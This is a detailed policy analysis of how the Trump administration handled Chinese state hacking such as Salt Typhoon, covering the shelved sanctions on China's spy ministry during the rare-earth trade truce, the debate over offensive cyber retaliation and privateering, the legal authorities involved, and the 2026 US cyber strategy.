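Trump addressed the intrusions in a White House interview with Maria Bartiromo of Fox News on 27 June 2025, which Fox broadcast two days later, according to Roll Call's *Maria Bartiromo Interviews Donald Trump on Fox News Sunday Morning Futures* (2025). Bartiromo said that China had "hacked into our telecom system" and stolen intellectual property, brought up fentanyl and Covid, and asked how he could trust such a country on economics. Trump answered, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*.

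Her question combined several complaints, so it is unclear what Trump meant by "that". He most likely meant spying on networks, which the United States does. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the NSA broke into the systems of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecom equipment.

He repeated the point in April 2026, when Bartiromo asked what response he was considering to a recent cyberattack. She did not name the incident but said the FBI had reported it and officials had attributed it to China. "They do it to us, we do it to them," he said, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He declined to say when the United States had last carried out such an attack. When Bartiromo asked whether the matter would go unaddressed, he said he would "address things" and then turned to his tariffs on Chinese cars.

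Trump's view is not unusual among people who work in intelligence. After the 2015 theft of the federal personnel files, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said publicly that one had to "salute" the Chinese for it and that American spies would have done the same if they could. But a president's words carry more weight with a foreign government. An intelligence service that hears the victim's head of state call its spying normal will lower its estimate of *q*, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence calculation. Beijing could also cite the remark to oppose any later sanctions.

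The rest of the government continued to respond to Chinese hacking. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, over other hacking campaigns, and the Treasury sanctioned one of the hackers and his company. On 27 August, two months after the Fox interview, US and allied agencies published their advisory on the telecom intrusions. Besides Sichuan Juxinhe, it named Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology.

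The advisory was a public response to Salt Typhoon, though it imposed no penalty, so Axios overstated the case in December when it wrote that the administration had "yet to mount any public response." Sichuan Juxinhe was already under sanctions, and no US sanctions on the other two companies have become public. Sanctioning them would have been the obvious next step, and the reported plan of late 2025 did include contractors.

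### What each side gained from the truce

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed their truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. During that year's trade war, tariffs on both sides had risen past 100 per cent. In April China also restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, smartphones and military equipment, and in October it announced a much wider licensing regime. Export restrictions hurt more than tariffs because an importer can pay a tariff, but a factory without magnets has to stop work. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent.

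The main American gain was relief from these controls, as China suspended the October ones for a year. According to a White House fact sheet summarised by Fortune (2025), China would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would in effect remove several earlier restrictions. China also promised to buy American farm products and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

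In return, the United States dropped a threatened 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, reduced some existing tariffs and paused others for another year. The administration also reportedly decided against major new export controls, a decision that would have greatly benefited Chinese technology companies.

The White House appears to have overstated what it gained from the deal. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) cites Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who pointed out a year later that China's general licensing requirements remained in force, as did a separate ban on exports to US military users. In early November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still urging China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". China can slow deliveries without formally leaving the truce, so Washington has to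 worry about Beijing's willingness to cooperate even while the truce remains in place.

None of the truce's published terms concerned hacking. In 2015, according to press reports at the time, the Obama administration prepared sanctions over commercial cyber theft but held them back before Xi's state visit. During the visit, Xi promised not to support such theft, though whether China kept the promise is disputed. Trump's administration is not known to have asked for a similar commitment in Busan.

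### The suspended sanctions

The Financial Times published its story on 3 December 2025. According to the fullest summary, Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025), the United States had been planning to sanction the MSS and contractors it allegedly used in the telecom campaign. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the plan had been "put on hold" to avoid undermining the détente with China. Several people said the administration now wanted "stability" until the United States depended less on Chinese rare earths. Officials also said Trump wanted to protect his planned spring visit to Beijing.

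Two sources said the White House enforced this policy by having Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff, make sure that no department took an action that could threaten the détente. Miller got the role after Bessent complained that a White House memo raising concerns about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had taken him by surprise. If this is right, the sanctions were among many measures that now had to pass a political check.

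Every other account of the pause rests on this one Financial Times story. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the White House did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Some retellings are also unreliable on details. Firstpost wrote that the administration was planning major new export controls, whereas Reuters understood the Financial Times to say that it was not. doi.dk's *Sources* (2025) at one point describes the sanctions as already imposed. The contractors' names, the legal authority, the stage the paperwork had reached and the person who made the decision are all unknown.

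There are still good reasons to believe the core of the story. The administration did not deny it. A Treasury spokesperson declined to comment to Axios, and an unnamed US official said only that the administration wanted mutually beneficial trade "without compromising on our national and economic security". Its other decisions that month were consistent with the story. On 8 December Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. On 23 December the US Trade Representative concluded that China's practices in the semiconductor trade were unfair but delayed any additional tariff until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

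It is harder to judge how much the United States gave up by not sanctioning the MSS. It has sanctioned MSS contractors before but apparently never the ministry itself, though it has sanctioned other countries' intelligence services, including Russia's FSB and GRU in 2016 and Iran's intelligence ministry. The MSS presumably keeps no property in America under its own name, so a freeze would have had little effect on it. The sanctions could have done more harm to banks and companies that deal with the ministry, some of which might have been large Chinese state firms, but only if the Treasury was prepared to pursue them. Without that enforcement, the sanctions would mostly have offended a powerful part of the Chinese state.

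The fear that China would retaliate by restricting mineral exports was reasonable. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which most observers took as retaliation. If Trump expected a similar response in late 2025, he would have been weighing a largely symbolic punishment against the risk of losing supplies that American factories could not replace.

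Critics thought the US gained too little from the decision. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Financial Times he feared that the policy was "simply concessions masquerading as strategy". Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios, "We've made ourselves into a big target." He was less critical of the pause itself, saying that earlier administrations had also softened their criticism of China during economic negotiations and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were all still possible. He would worry if the pause turned out to be more than "a short-term, tactical decision".

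### What has changed since December 2025

The pause appears to have lasted at least a year, because there are no public reports of the Treasury sanctioning the MSS or any contractor over the telecom breaches since it began.

The spying also continued. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon was believed to have broken into email systems used by staff of the House committee on China and by aides on the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees. According to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*, the intrusion was discovered in December, and a person familiar with it said it was unclear whether the hackers had read any messages. A security company's chief executive told ITPro that the activity had gone undetected "for years", but nothing else in the article supports him. Nobody has said when the intruders got in. It may have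 been before the pause, so the case cannot show that the pause encouraged them. It does suggest that neither Biden's sanctions nor the August advisory had deterred them. In February the FBI said the Salt Typhoon threat was continuing.

In March 2026, the same month the White House published its cyber strategy, the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers for sale. This would have done little against the telecom intrusions, because the hackers exploited carrier equipment from American manufacturers. The ban is more relevant to groups that hijack home routers to hide their traffic, but those groups often use old devices, which it does not remove. It also covers every foreign country, which makes it an unlikely way to punish China.

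The bipartisan House report of August 2026 on Chinese state carriers was more pointed, tying the carriers' remaining footholds to Salt Typhoon, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). The public evidence for that link is thin. The report matters more for what it shows about enforcement, since state carriers still had a presence in American networks twenty months after the Commerce Department threatened China Telecom with a wider ban.

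Later that month the Justice Department seized three internet domains used by QTFY, a separate Chinese state-backed operation run from a front company in Nanjing. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that QTFY's targets had included the Federal Reserve, NASA, three national laboratories and telecom providers. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, described the seizures as "going on the offensive". They came about a month before Xi was due at the White House. The truce evidently still allowed some action against Chinese state hacking, and some publicity for it.

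Xi arrived on 24 September. Before the visit, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks, according to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). This concern was about future attacks, and officials are not known to have brought up the telecom breaches. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also reports new mechanisms for trade and investment, but notes that the hardest disputes, including Taiwan and technology, remained unresolved.

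Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) describes a shift in the balance of power towards Xi after the US backed down on tariffs. Trump had been holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan since his visit to Beijing in May and had called it a "very good negotiating chip". If he was willing to bargain with arms for Taiwan, he was probably also willing to negotiate over sanctions on a spy agency.

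Bessent announced on the eve of the summit that the truce would run until January, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). China confirmed this on 9 November and gave 10 January 2027 as the new end date. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) relays Beijing's account of the meeting, which covers trade, drug smuggling, telecom and internet fraud, deportations, human control of AI and Taiwan. The list does not include state hacking, but Beijing would have had no reason to mention it, and the White House had not yet published its own account.

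Xi is expected in Miami in December for the G20 summit, where he would meet Trump for the fourth time this year. Pearl's hope for a short pause looks doubtful, because for most of 2026 a meeting between the two leaders was never more than a few months away. The policy described by the Financial Times' sources suggests an even longer wait, since new mines and refineries outside China will take years to build.

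### Normal espionage or a price for rare earths

Officials drew up sanctions against the MSS, so at least part of the administration wanted to penalise the telecom espionage rather than accept it as normal. According to the Financial Times, the decision not to impose them frustrated the China hawks among Trump's officials. Trump's two interviews show that he was less indignant than the hawks, but not that he would have blocked the sanctions if they had no drawbacks.

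The order of events favours the trade explanation. The administration charged and sanctioned other Chinese hackers in March 2025, when the tariff war was escalating and there was no détente to protect. It published the advisory in August, after Trump's remark. If officials shelved the sanctions for the sake of the truce, the plan to impose them must still have been in place several months after the remark.

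The trade truce does not fully explain the administration's response to Salt Typhoon, because Washington still sanctioned Chinese companies for other reasons. In August 2026 it penalised Chinese entities that it accused of helping to finance Iran. On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. By early November it had sanctioned two more companies over alleged links to oil shipping for Cuba, and China "expressed serious concern".

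A 2023 law helps explain the sanctions in the Ding case. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the law requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and that the sanctions in this case mainly stop Americans from investing in the five entities. No comparable law requires a president to punish espionage against the government. The case also fits the American distinction between commercial theft and national security espionage.

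So Washington was willing to annoy Beijing in 2026 when it cared enough about the purpose, or when the target was a company of no great importance to Xi. Sanctions on the MSS met neither condition, because they would have hit a ministry at the centre of the Chinese state in response to conduct that the president described as mutual. The administration therefore probably dropped them for two reasons. They would have endangered the truce, and Trump's view of espionage made him unwilling to risk much for them. The evidence for the first reason comes from anonymous sources and for the second from Trump's television interviews, so neither is certain. Alternatively, officials may simply have concluded that the sanctions would achieve little and used the truce as a convenient reason to drop them.

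Events may soon help distinguish between these explanations. On 25 November 2026 the administration announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond. The truce expires on 10 January, and China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expires on 27 January. If the truce collapses and the Treasury then sanctions the MSS, concern about trade had probably held it back. That explanation will look much weaker if the sanctions still do not come after a collapse.

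## The calls for offensive retaliation in 2025

Beginning in the winter of 2024–25, several officials and senators called for American hackers to act against China, a much harsher response than the sanctions the administration shelved in late 2025. Most of them made the case in public, so their calls are better documented than the suspended sanctions, but few said what the hackers should attack, what would justify an attack or what it would achieve.

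### What each of them asked for

Mike Waltz was among the first to call for offensive retaliation. In a December 2024 television interview, he said the country should go on offense and impose harsher consequences on the private and state hackers who stole American data and spied on Americans. He thought Volt Typhoon's footholds in water systems, power grids and ports were worse than the theft and spying. He did not say what the United States should target or how much spying would justify retaliation.

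Trump removed Waltz as national security adviser on 1 May 2025. The same day, Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, described the White House's thinking at the RSA Conference, a security industry gathering in San Francisco. He spoke of "destigmatizing and normalizing" offensive operations and of responding "in kind" to foreign aggression, according to The Record's *NSC official*. He gave no threshold for a response beyond "foreign aggression". He called deterrence in cybersecurity "actually very hard" in CyberScoop's *National Security Council cyber lead wants to ‘normalize’ offensive operations* (2025), and promised mainly to make attacks harder, for instance by degrading the attackers' tools. He answered the usual worry about escalation by arguing that not responding was "escalatory in its own right", because an opponent who meets no resistance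 comes to treat hacking the United States as normal.

Sean Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, became national cyber director, the president's main adviser on cyber policy, in August 2025. At his confirmation hearing in June he said he wanted adversaries to learn that hacking is "not a cost-free endeavor", according to The Record's *Trump’s national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* (2025). He called Salt Typhoon evidence that China was the biggest threat in cyberspace, but then described Volt Typhoon instead, complaining that China was "squatting" on critical infrastructure and could use its access at a time of its choosing. He proposed to "impose strategic dilemmas on our adversaries". In the White House's *U.S. Senate Confirms Sean Cairncross as the National Cyber Director* (2025), he said that the United States "must dominate the cyber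 domain". In September he called the two Typhoons together "the most egregious examples of China's audacity" and said China would not change "if we're ambiguous about it", as Combs (2025) reported in *'We have to act' on China, says Trump cybersecurity adviser*. He did not specify a target or a threshold for action in any of these statements.

Katherine Sutton, previously Cyber Command's chief technology adviser, became the Pentagon's cyber policy leader. The Senate held her hearing on 6 May and confirmed her on 18 September, as DefenseScoop's *Katherine Sutton confirmed as Pentagon cyber policy leader* (2025) reported. She told senators that defences alone would not deter an adversary and that she would strengthen offensive capabilities to give the president options. She came closer than the others to defining a threshold for a response. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance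 Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, she wrote that cyberattacks which cause significant physical damage, disrupt critical infrastructure, target civilians or clearly aim to harm the economy or the military "could be viewed as an act of war" and should meet "a decisive and proportionate response". On most readings, Salt Typhoon's spying falls below that threshold.

Senator Mark Warner's proposal was the most concrete, and it specifically addressed Salt Typhoon. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he said that American diplomats would have more leverage if they could threaten to break into Chinese networks just as China had broken into American ones. Uren (2025), in *Why America Needs Its Own Salt Typhoon*, quotes the remark from Politico. Warner hoped the threat would get the intruders, who were still in the American networks, to leave. He thought the alternative of forcing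 them out was hopeless, because replacing old equipment could cost the carriers tens of billions of dollars and a full eviction might take 50,000 people and a 12-hour shutdown of the phone network.

Senator Mark Warner told the Washington Post in November 2024 that the hackers were still in the networks, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Top senator calls Salt Typhoon the worst telecom hack* (2024). In December 2025 he still believed they were there, though the intelligence agencies were giving him "conflicting" assessments, the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025) reported.

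Among Senate Republicans, Dan Sullivan of Alaska complained around the time of the Commerce Committee's December 2024 hearing that the United States was "the cyber punching bag of the world" and that nobody feared it. Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon attacks prompt talk of hacking back against China* (2024) covered the hearing. Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked Sutton whether the country had been in "a defensive crouch". Josh Hawley of Missouri warned at Cairncross's hearing that foreign actors had practically unlimited access to Americans' calls, but he asked about the way forward and did not propose an attack.

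Democrats and independents also called for retaliation. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, backed more offensive operations. Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Cotton sponsored an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would give the defence secretary about a year and a half to produce a deterrence strategy. King was open to a non-cyber response. "It can be some other kind of response, but it has to hurt," he said in Government Executive's *‘Whole-of-nation’ effort needed to deter nation-state hackers* (2025).

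### Four kinds of proposal

Advocates of offence used the same terms for four different ideas: punishing China in kind, disrupting the hackers' infrastructure, holding Chinese systems at risk and licensing private firms to attack.

Under Warner's proposal, the United States would do to China what China did to it, or threaten to, until both governments concluded that they would be better off stopping. Because the original act was espionage, the punishment would also be espionage and need not damage any systems. The threat works only if Chinese leaders expect something worse than the American spying they already assume. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the NSA was almost certainly collecting from selected targets in Chinese networks and took Warner to mean a campaign on Salt Typhoon's scale. Trump said that June that the United States already hacks China, which made such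 a campaign harder to present as a new penalty.

Uren would have started the campaign without making the threat first. He argued that Americans can protect themselves with encrypted apps, as their government had advised, while Beijing discourages such apps because it wants to monitor its own population. The NSA would therefore gain more than its Chinese counterparts if both countries freely hacked each other's phone networks. This is a good argument for collecting intelligence, but it has little to do with retaliation because it would hold even if China never withdrew from US networks.

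Bulazel mostly described disruption, the idea behind persistent engagement, in which operators wipe, seize or expose the servers, hijacked devices and software that a hacking group depends on. He said that if officials know which flaw an opponent plans to exploit, they can get companies to patch it and "maybe conduct an operation against the adversary". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar proposal at the December 2024 hearing, but he wanted Washington to first tell Beijing that it had gone too far. If the spying continued, Cyber Command and the NSA would draw up a "menu of responses" against the infrastructure China uses to launch its attacks.

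Uren describes an operation of this type against criminals. Australia's signals intelligence agency got into the systems of Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to hackers, and deleted data. Australia, Britain and the United States then imposed sanctions, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers. Zservers' business depended on those machines and on its customers' trust. Salt Typhoon was a poorer target because it worked largely through the carriers' own routers and through rented servers that it could replace. *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025) notes that the allied advisory of August 2025 also found no publicly known network of hijacked devices behind the activity.

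Cotton wanted capabilities that could "hold at risk the things that they hold most dear", according to DefenseScoop's *Senators press DOD cyber policy nominee to push for deterrence doctrine* (2025). To hold a system at risk, operators break into it in advance, keep their access and make sure the other side knows they could use it. This is pre-positioning, which the United States objects to in Volt Typhoon. It makes more sense as a response to a possible future attack than to past spying, because few leaders in Beijing would believe that Washington would black out a Chinese city over stolen call records.

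King wanted to add a public doctrine, like the one for nuclear weapons, because "if it's not stated, a deterrent doesn't work". The comparison is weak in one respect, because a country can display a missile without making it useless, but if China learns which of its systems the Americans have entered, it can find and fix the flaw. The Armed Services Committee asked Sutton how the Pentagon should decide what to reveal, and she promised to review the matter. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, made the easier request that the Pentagon be as candid about its cyber operations as it was about air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

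The most radical idea was to let private firms carry out the attacks. Its supporters cited letters of marque, the licences under which governments once let privately owned ships raid enemy vessels. Congress can still grant them under the US Constitution. Government Executive reported that Trump administration officials and industry partners had discussed privateering contracts as a model for private hacking against China. Bulazel was more guarded in Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025), which the outlet later corrected on this point. He said people had taken proposals to expand private hacking "to the absolute extremes", though he supported rethinking how the government responds to attacks on companies. Cairncross spoke of "concepts of operation to enable our extremely capable private sector", which may or may not have included hacking. The White House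 returned to the subject in its 2026 cyber strategy.

On 15 August 2025, David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 4988 in the House. The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would authorise the president to issue letters of marque against members of criminal enterprises involved in cybercrime. His office used a different name for the bill in *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, 2025) and described the targets as syndicates, some backed by foreign governments, that prey on elderly Americans and steal intellectual property.

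The licence holders would seize people and property outside the United States. That suits a fraud gang, which has money to take, but an intelligence service's server holds little that a private firm could lawfully sell, so the old incentive of a share in what is seized largely disappears. According to an automated summary on Congress.wiki's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025), the bill could reach a foreign government in some cases, but only if the president first found that the government belonged to a criminal enterprise. PolicySoup's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) listed the bill as still before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

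### The money in the budget law

Congress provided $1 billion for "offensive cyber operations" in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Robinson and Forsythe (2025), in *Big Beautiful Bill Includes Funding for Offensive Cyber Operations*, say that the money covers four years and will mainly strengthen Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead American forces in a war with China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. earmarks $1B for 'offensive cyber operations'* gives the same total. The law does not specify the operations or their targets.

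The same law gave Cyber Command $250 million for artificial intelligence. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025) lists this money as part of a $1.219 billion item, most of which is unrelated to Cyber Command, so adding the two figures would count the $250 million twice.

Robinson and Forsythe also write that the law cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence, but they have probably confused it with the administration's annual budget request, which proposed cutting $451 million and about 1,000 posts from CISA. Still, the government's priorities were clear, since Congress provided a billion dollars for offensive operations in the same summer that the White House was trying to shrink the civilian agency that helps companies defend themselves.

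The wording does not connect the money with the telecom intrusions. Its place among funds for Indo-Pacific Command suggests preparation for a war over Taiwan, which is much closer to Cotton's idea of holding Chinese systems at risk than to a reprisal for spying.

### The law that already applied

Bulazel said American operators had been "so handcuffed or put in a straight jacket", but the legal restrictions were already loose on paper. Under section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, the president and the defence secretary must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. They may then authorise Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat, and deter" the attacks. The section does not require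 the attacks to have killed anyone or damaged anything.

Whether the section covers Salt Typhoon depends on the meaning of "attacks". Lawyers often reserve the word for operations that damage or disrupt, and copying call records does neither. But the section gives attempts to influence American elections as an example, so Congress evidently meant the word more broadly. An administration could have made a respectable case that the section applied, especially since the hackers changed settings on the carriers' routers. No public document shows that any president has made the required finding about the telecom intrusions.

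The same act declared clandestine military operations in cyberspace a traditional military activity. This exempted Cyber Command from the covert action procedure, under which the president must sign a written finding for each programme. It also let the command prepare in foreign networks before any fighting begins, which it must do to hold systems at risk.

Presidential rules govern who approves a cyber operation. Barack Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for operations with significant consequences, after a review in which several departments could object. Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum remains classified, but according to press accounts it lets the president delegate approval of defined missions to the defence secretary, and Biden later revised it but kept most of it. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the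 acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in April 2025 that the memorandum had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold, DefenseScoop reported.

The NSA already breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so Warner's campaign in Chinese telecom systems needed no new law. In the United States, the FBI can seek a warrant to access infected computers remotely when they are in five or more judicial districts. Simmons, who describes this power, thought the FBI should use it more often.

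The advocates needed new legislation for only one of their four ideas, the licensing of private firms, because the federal computer crime law forbids hacking back. The other three required a president willing to order them. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese espionage, told senators in December 2024 that capability was not the issue and that "it is absolutely a political will" question. Sutton said the 2018 authorities deserved another look because attacks were getting faster and artificial intelligence was arriving. But when the committee asked whether the Pentagon lacked any power it needed for deterrence, she named none. The classified rules may contain obstacles that outsiders cannot see, but the White House wrote those rules and could change them.

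Simmons proposed a different kind of law, in which Congress would set thresholds and require the president to launch a proportionate response once an attack crosses them. The president would have the power to respond either way, but the threat of a response is more credible if the president has no choice. Presidents of both parties guard their discretion over military operations, so none is likely to sign such a law.

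### Whether Salt Typhoon caused the turn

The timing suggests that the Salt Typhoon intrusions prompted the calls for retaliation. At a December 2024 hearing on the telecom breaches, witnesses recommended hitting back. MalwareTech's *The US Needs A New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025) dates the talk of "hacking back" to the discovery of Salt Typhoon and notes that people meant different things by it. Some wanted to do to China what it was doing to the United States, while others wanted to go further and attack Chinese infrastructure.

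Most of the ideas behind these calls predated the breaches, and several of their supporters had argued for them before. King had raised deterrence at almost every cyber hearing of the Armed Services Committee in recent years. In 2018 he asked General Paul Nakasone, then the nominee to lead Cyber Command, whether adversaries feared the United States in cyberspace, and Nakasone said they did not. Persistent engagement, Memorandum 13 and section 1642 also date from that year. Bulazel had worked on cyber policy in Trump's first White House and had long advocated offensive tools. In December 2024, Axios' *Turning up the heat on China's telco hackers* (2024) predicted that Trump would lean further towards offence, and noted that his first administration had given the Pentagon broad authority for it.

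Volt Typhoon probably mattered more than Salt Typhoon to the officials who discussed military options. The Armed Services Committee's written questions about attacks on infrastructure focused on Volt Typhoon. Cairncross named both groups but described the danger in terms of sabotage. The Cipher Brief's *Defending Against a Digital Storm* reported that a House hearing in March 2025 grouped the two under the title "End the Typhoons". Anne Neuberger, who had led the Biden White House's response to the telecom breaches, opened her essay *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* with Salt Typhoon but proposed a red line against pre-positioning in specific kinds of infrastructure. People who began by discussing the spying tended to turn to sabotage, which is easier to threaten a response to.

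Crime also contributed to the calls for retaliation. Cyber Command had already disrupted ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, and advocates could cite those operations as a success. Schweikert's bill was a response to scams. wtfvote.us' *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) rates it an 88 per cent match with a bill from earlier in 2025 that would have issued letters of marque against drug cartels. Schweikert's bill seems to reuse that text, changing the target from cartels to scammers.

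The telecom breaches gave people who already favoured offence a larger audience, but they seem to have produced few new converts. Without Salt Typhoon, Schweikert would still have had his bill, and Cotton, King and Bulazel would still have had Volt Typhoon and their existing convictions. Warner's proposal would have had no basis, and Sullivan would have lost his best example. Earlier spying on a similar scale had not brought a public turn to offence. War on the Rocks called Salt Typhoon a "close cousin" of China's theft of federal personnel files in 2015 and Russia's SolarWinds campaign. By 2025, however, there was a different president, and Chinese hackers had been discovered in water and power systems.

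### Objections at the time

Many critics accepted that the United States could retaliate but doubted that its own networks were ready for what might follow. Neuberger thought presidents could not make persuasive threats because they lacked confidence that American defences would survive an exchange of attacks. Simmons agreed, and added that attacking Chinese hackers does not fix any of the vulnerabilities in the carriers' networks. Slotkin, who favoured offensive action, raised the same concern at Cairncross's hearing, telling him "You're going to be left holding the bag" as she criticised the cuts to CISA.

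Bulazel's answer, in September 2025, was that offence should be a "yes, and" and that the country still needed "normal blocking-and-tackling cyber defense", according to Nextgov/FCW's *US can focus on both offensive and defensive cyber* (2025). A government can in principle do both, but his colleagues' budget made that difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, written while the White House was preparing its 2026 strategy, calls the combination of more offence and less defence "a dangerous miscalculation".

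That essay also questioned whether past successes would carry over to China. The fuller copy reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, credits Cyber Command with real results against Islamic State's propaganda network, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs. China, however, can draw on a large system of contractors, universities and technology firms.

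Axios noted that retaliating against a spying campaign could endanger America's own espionage. Simmons cites Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, who argue in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that the intelligence from a hidden foothold may be worth far more than an attack launched through it. Once operators use a foothold to break something, the victim starts looking for the way in. A speaker on a panel recorded in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cyber Intelligence* doubted that retaliation would make China back down, since Americans had not backed down after China's two great successes against them, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

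After another Senate Commerce Committee hearing in December 2025, War on the Rocks blamed the intrusions on the carriers' basic security failures and criticised Washington's habit of turning to dramatic fixes such as "hack back" operations. The carriers had still not convincingly shown that the intruders were gone.

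## The 2026 cyber strategy and the use of private companies

On 6 March 2026 the Trump administration turned the previous year's talk of offensive cyber operations into national policy. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) commits the government to disrupting hostile hackers abroad and promises companies a role. In August Trump signed a memorandum that allows approved companies to break into foreign computers on the government's behalf. But the strategy does not name China, and the memorandum excludes foreign intelligence services as targets.

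### What the first pillar promises

Under the first of the strategy's six pillars, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the government will use "the full suite" of its defensive and offensive cyber operations and try to defeat hackers before they enter American networks. It will also weaken their capabilities and use "all instruments of national power" to increase the consequences for attackers. In an earlier passage, the White House listed sanctions on "lawless foreign hacking companies" and the public exposure of online espionage among those instruments.

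Sanctions on hacking companies would suit the Salt Typhoon case well, but the administration had reportedly shelved them three months earlier to protect the trade truce.

The White House also promised not to confine its responses "to the 'cyber' realm". Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) agreed with this approach. In CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, she argued that some adversaries are willing to attack hospitals and water systems but the United States is not, so it cannot count on winning by hacking alone.

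The White House cited three past operations as proof that the threats are serious. The government had broken up online scammers' networks and seized $15 billion, supported the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and blinded Venezuela's defences during the January raid that captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The first operation targeted criminals, and in the other two American hackers supported a military attack. None was a reprisal for espionage or was aimed at China. The operations are good evidence of American skill but do little to show that Washington would use it against China, which can cut off supplies of rare earths.

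Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, found that the first pillar largely continued the offensive turn of 2018. Her assessment appeared in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of comments from RUSI, a British defence think tank. She also noticed an old confusion in the pillar, whose title implies that the United States can change an opponent's decisions by imposing costs, while much of the text describes using force to stop hackers, as persistent engagement does. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, likewise compared the pillar to a section of Biden's 2023 strategy on disrupting and dismantling hackers. Both identified the role of companies as the main change. Under the new strategy, the government will "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks".

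The White House did not explain what the incentives were or who would offer them. According to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026), the strategy has seven pages, compared with 40 for Trump's 2018 strategy and 39 for Biden's. It gives no agency a task or a deadline. Cairncross, the national cyber director, had promised an action plan, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found no sign of one five days after the release. Harding wrote that a plan existed and that much of it was classified. The plan may therefore contain undisclosed measures against China.

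### Why the strategy does not name China

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* (2026) quotes the complaint in the first Trump administration's 2018 strategy that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea used cyberspace to challenge the United States, "often with a recklessness they would never consider in other domains." The 2026 strategy names no government as an adversary and mentions Iran and Venezuela only as places where American operations succeeded.

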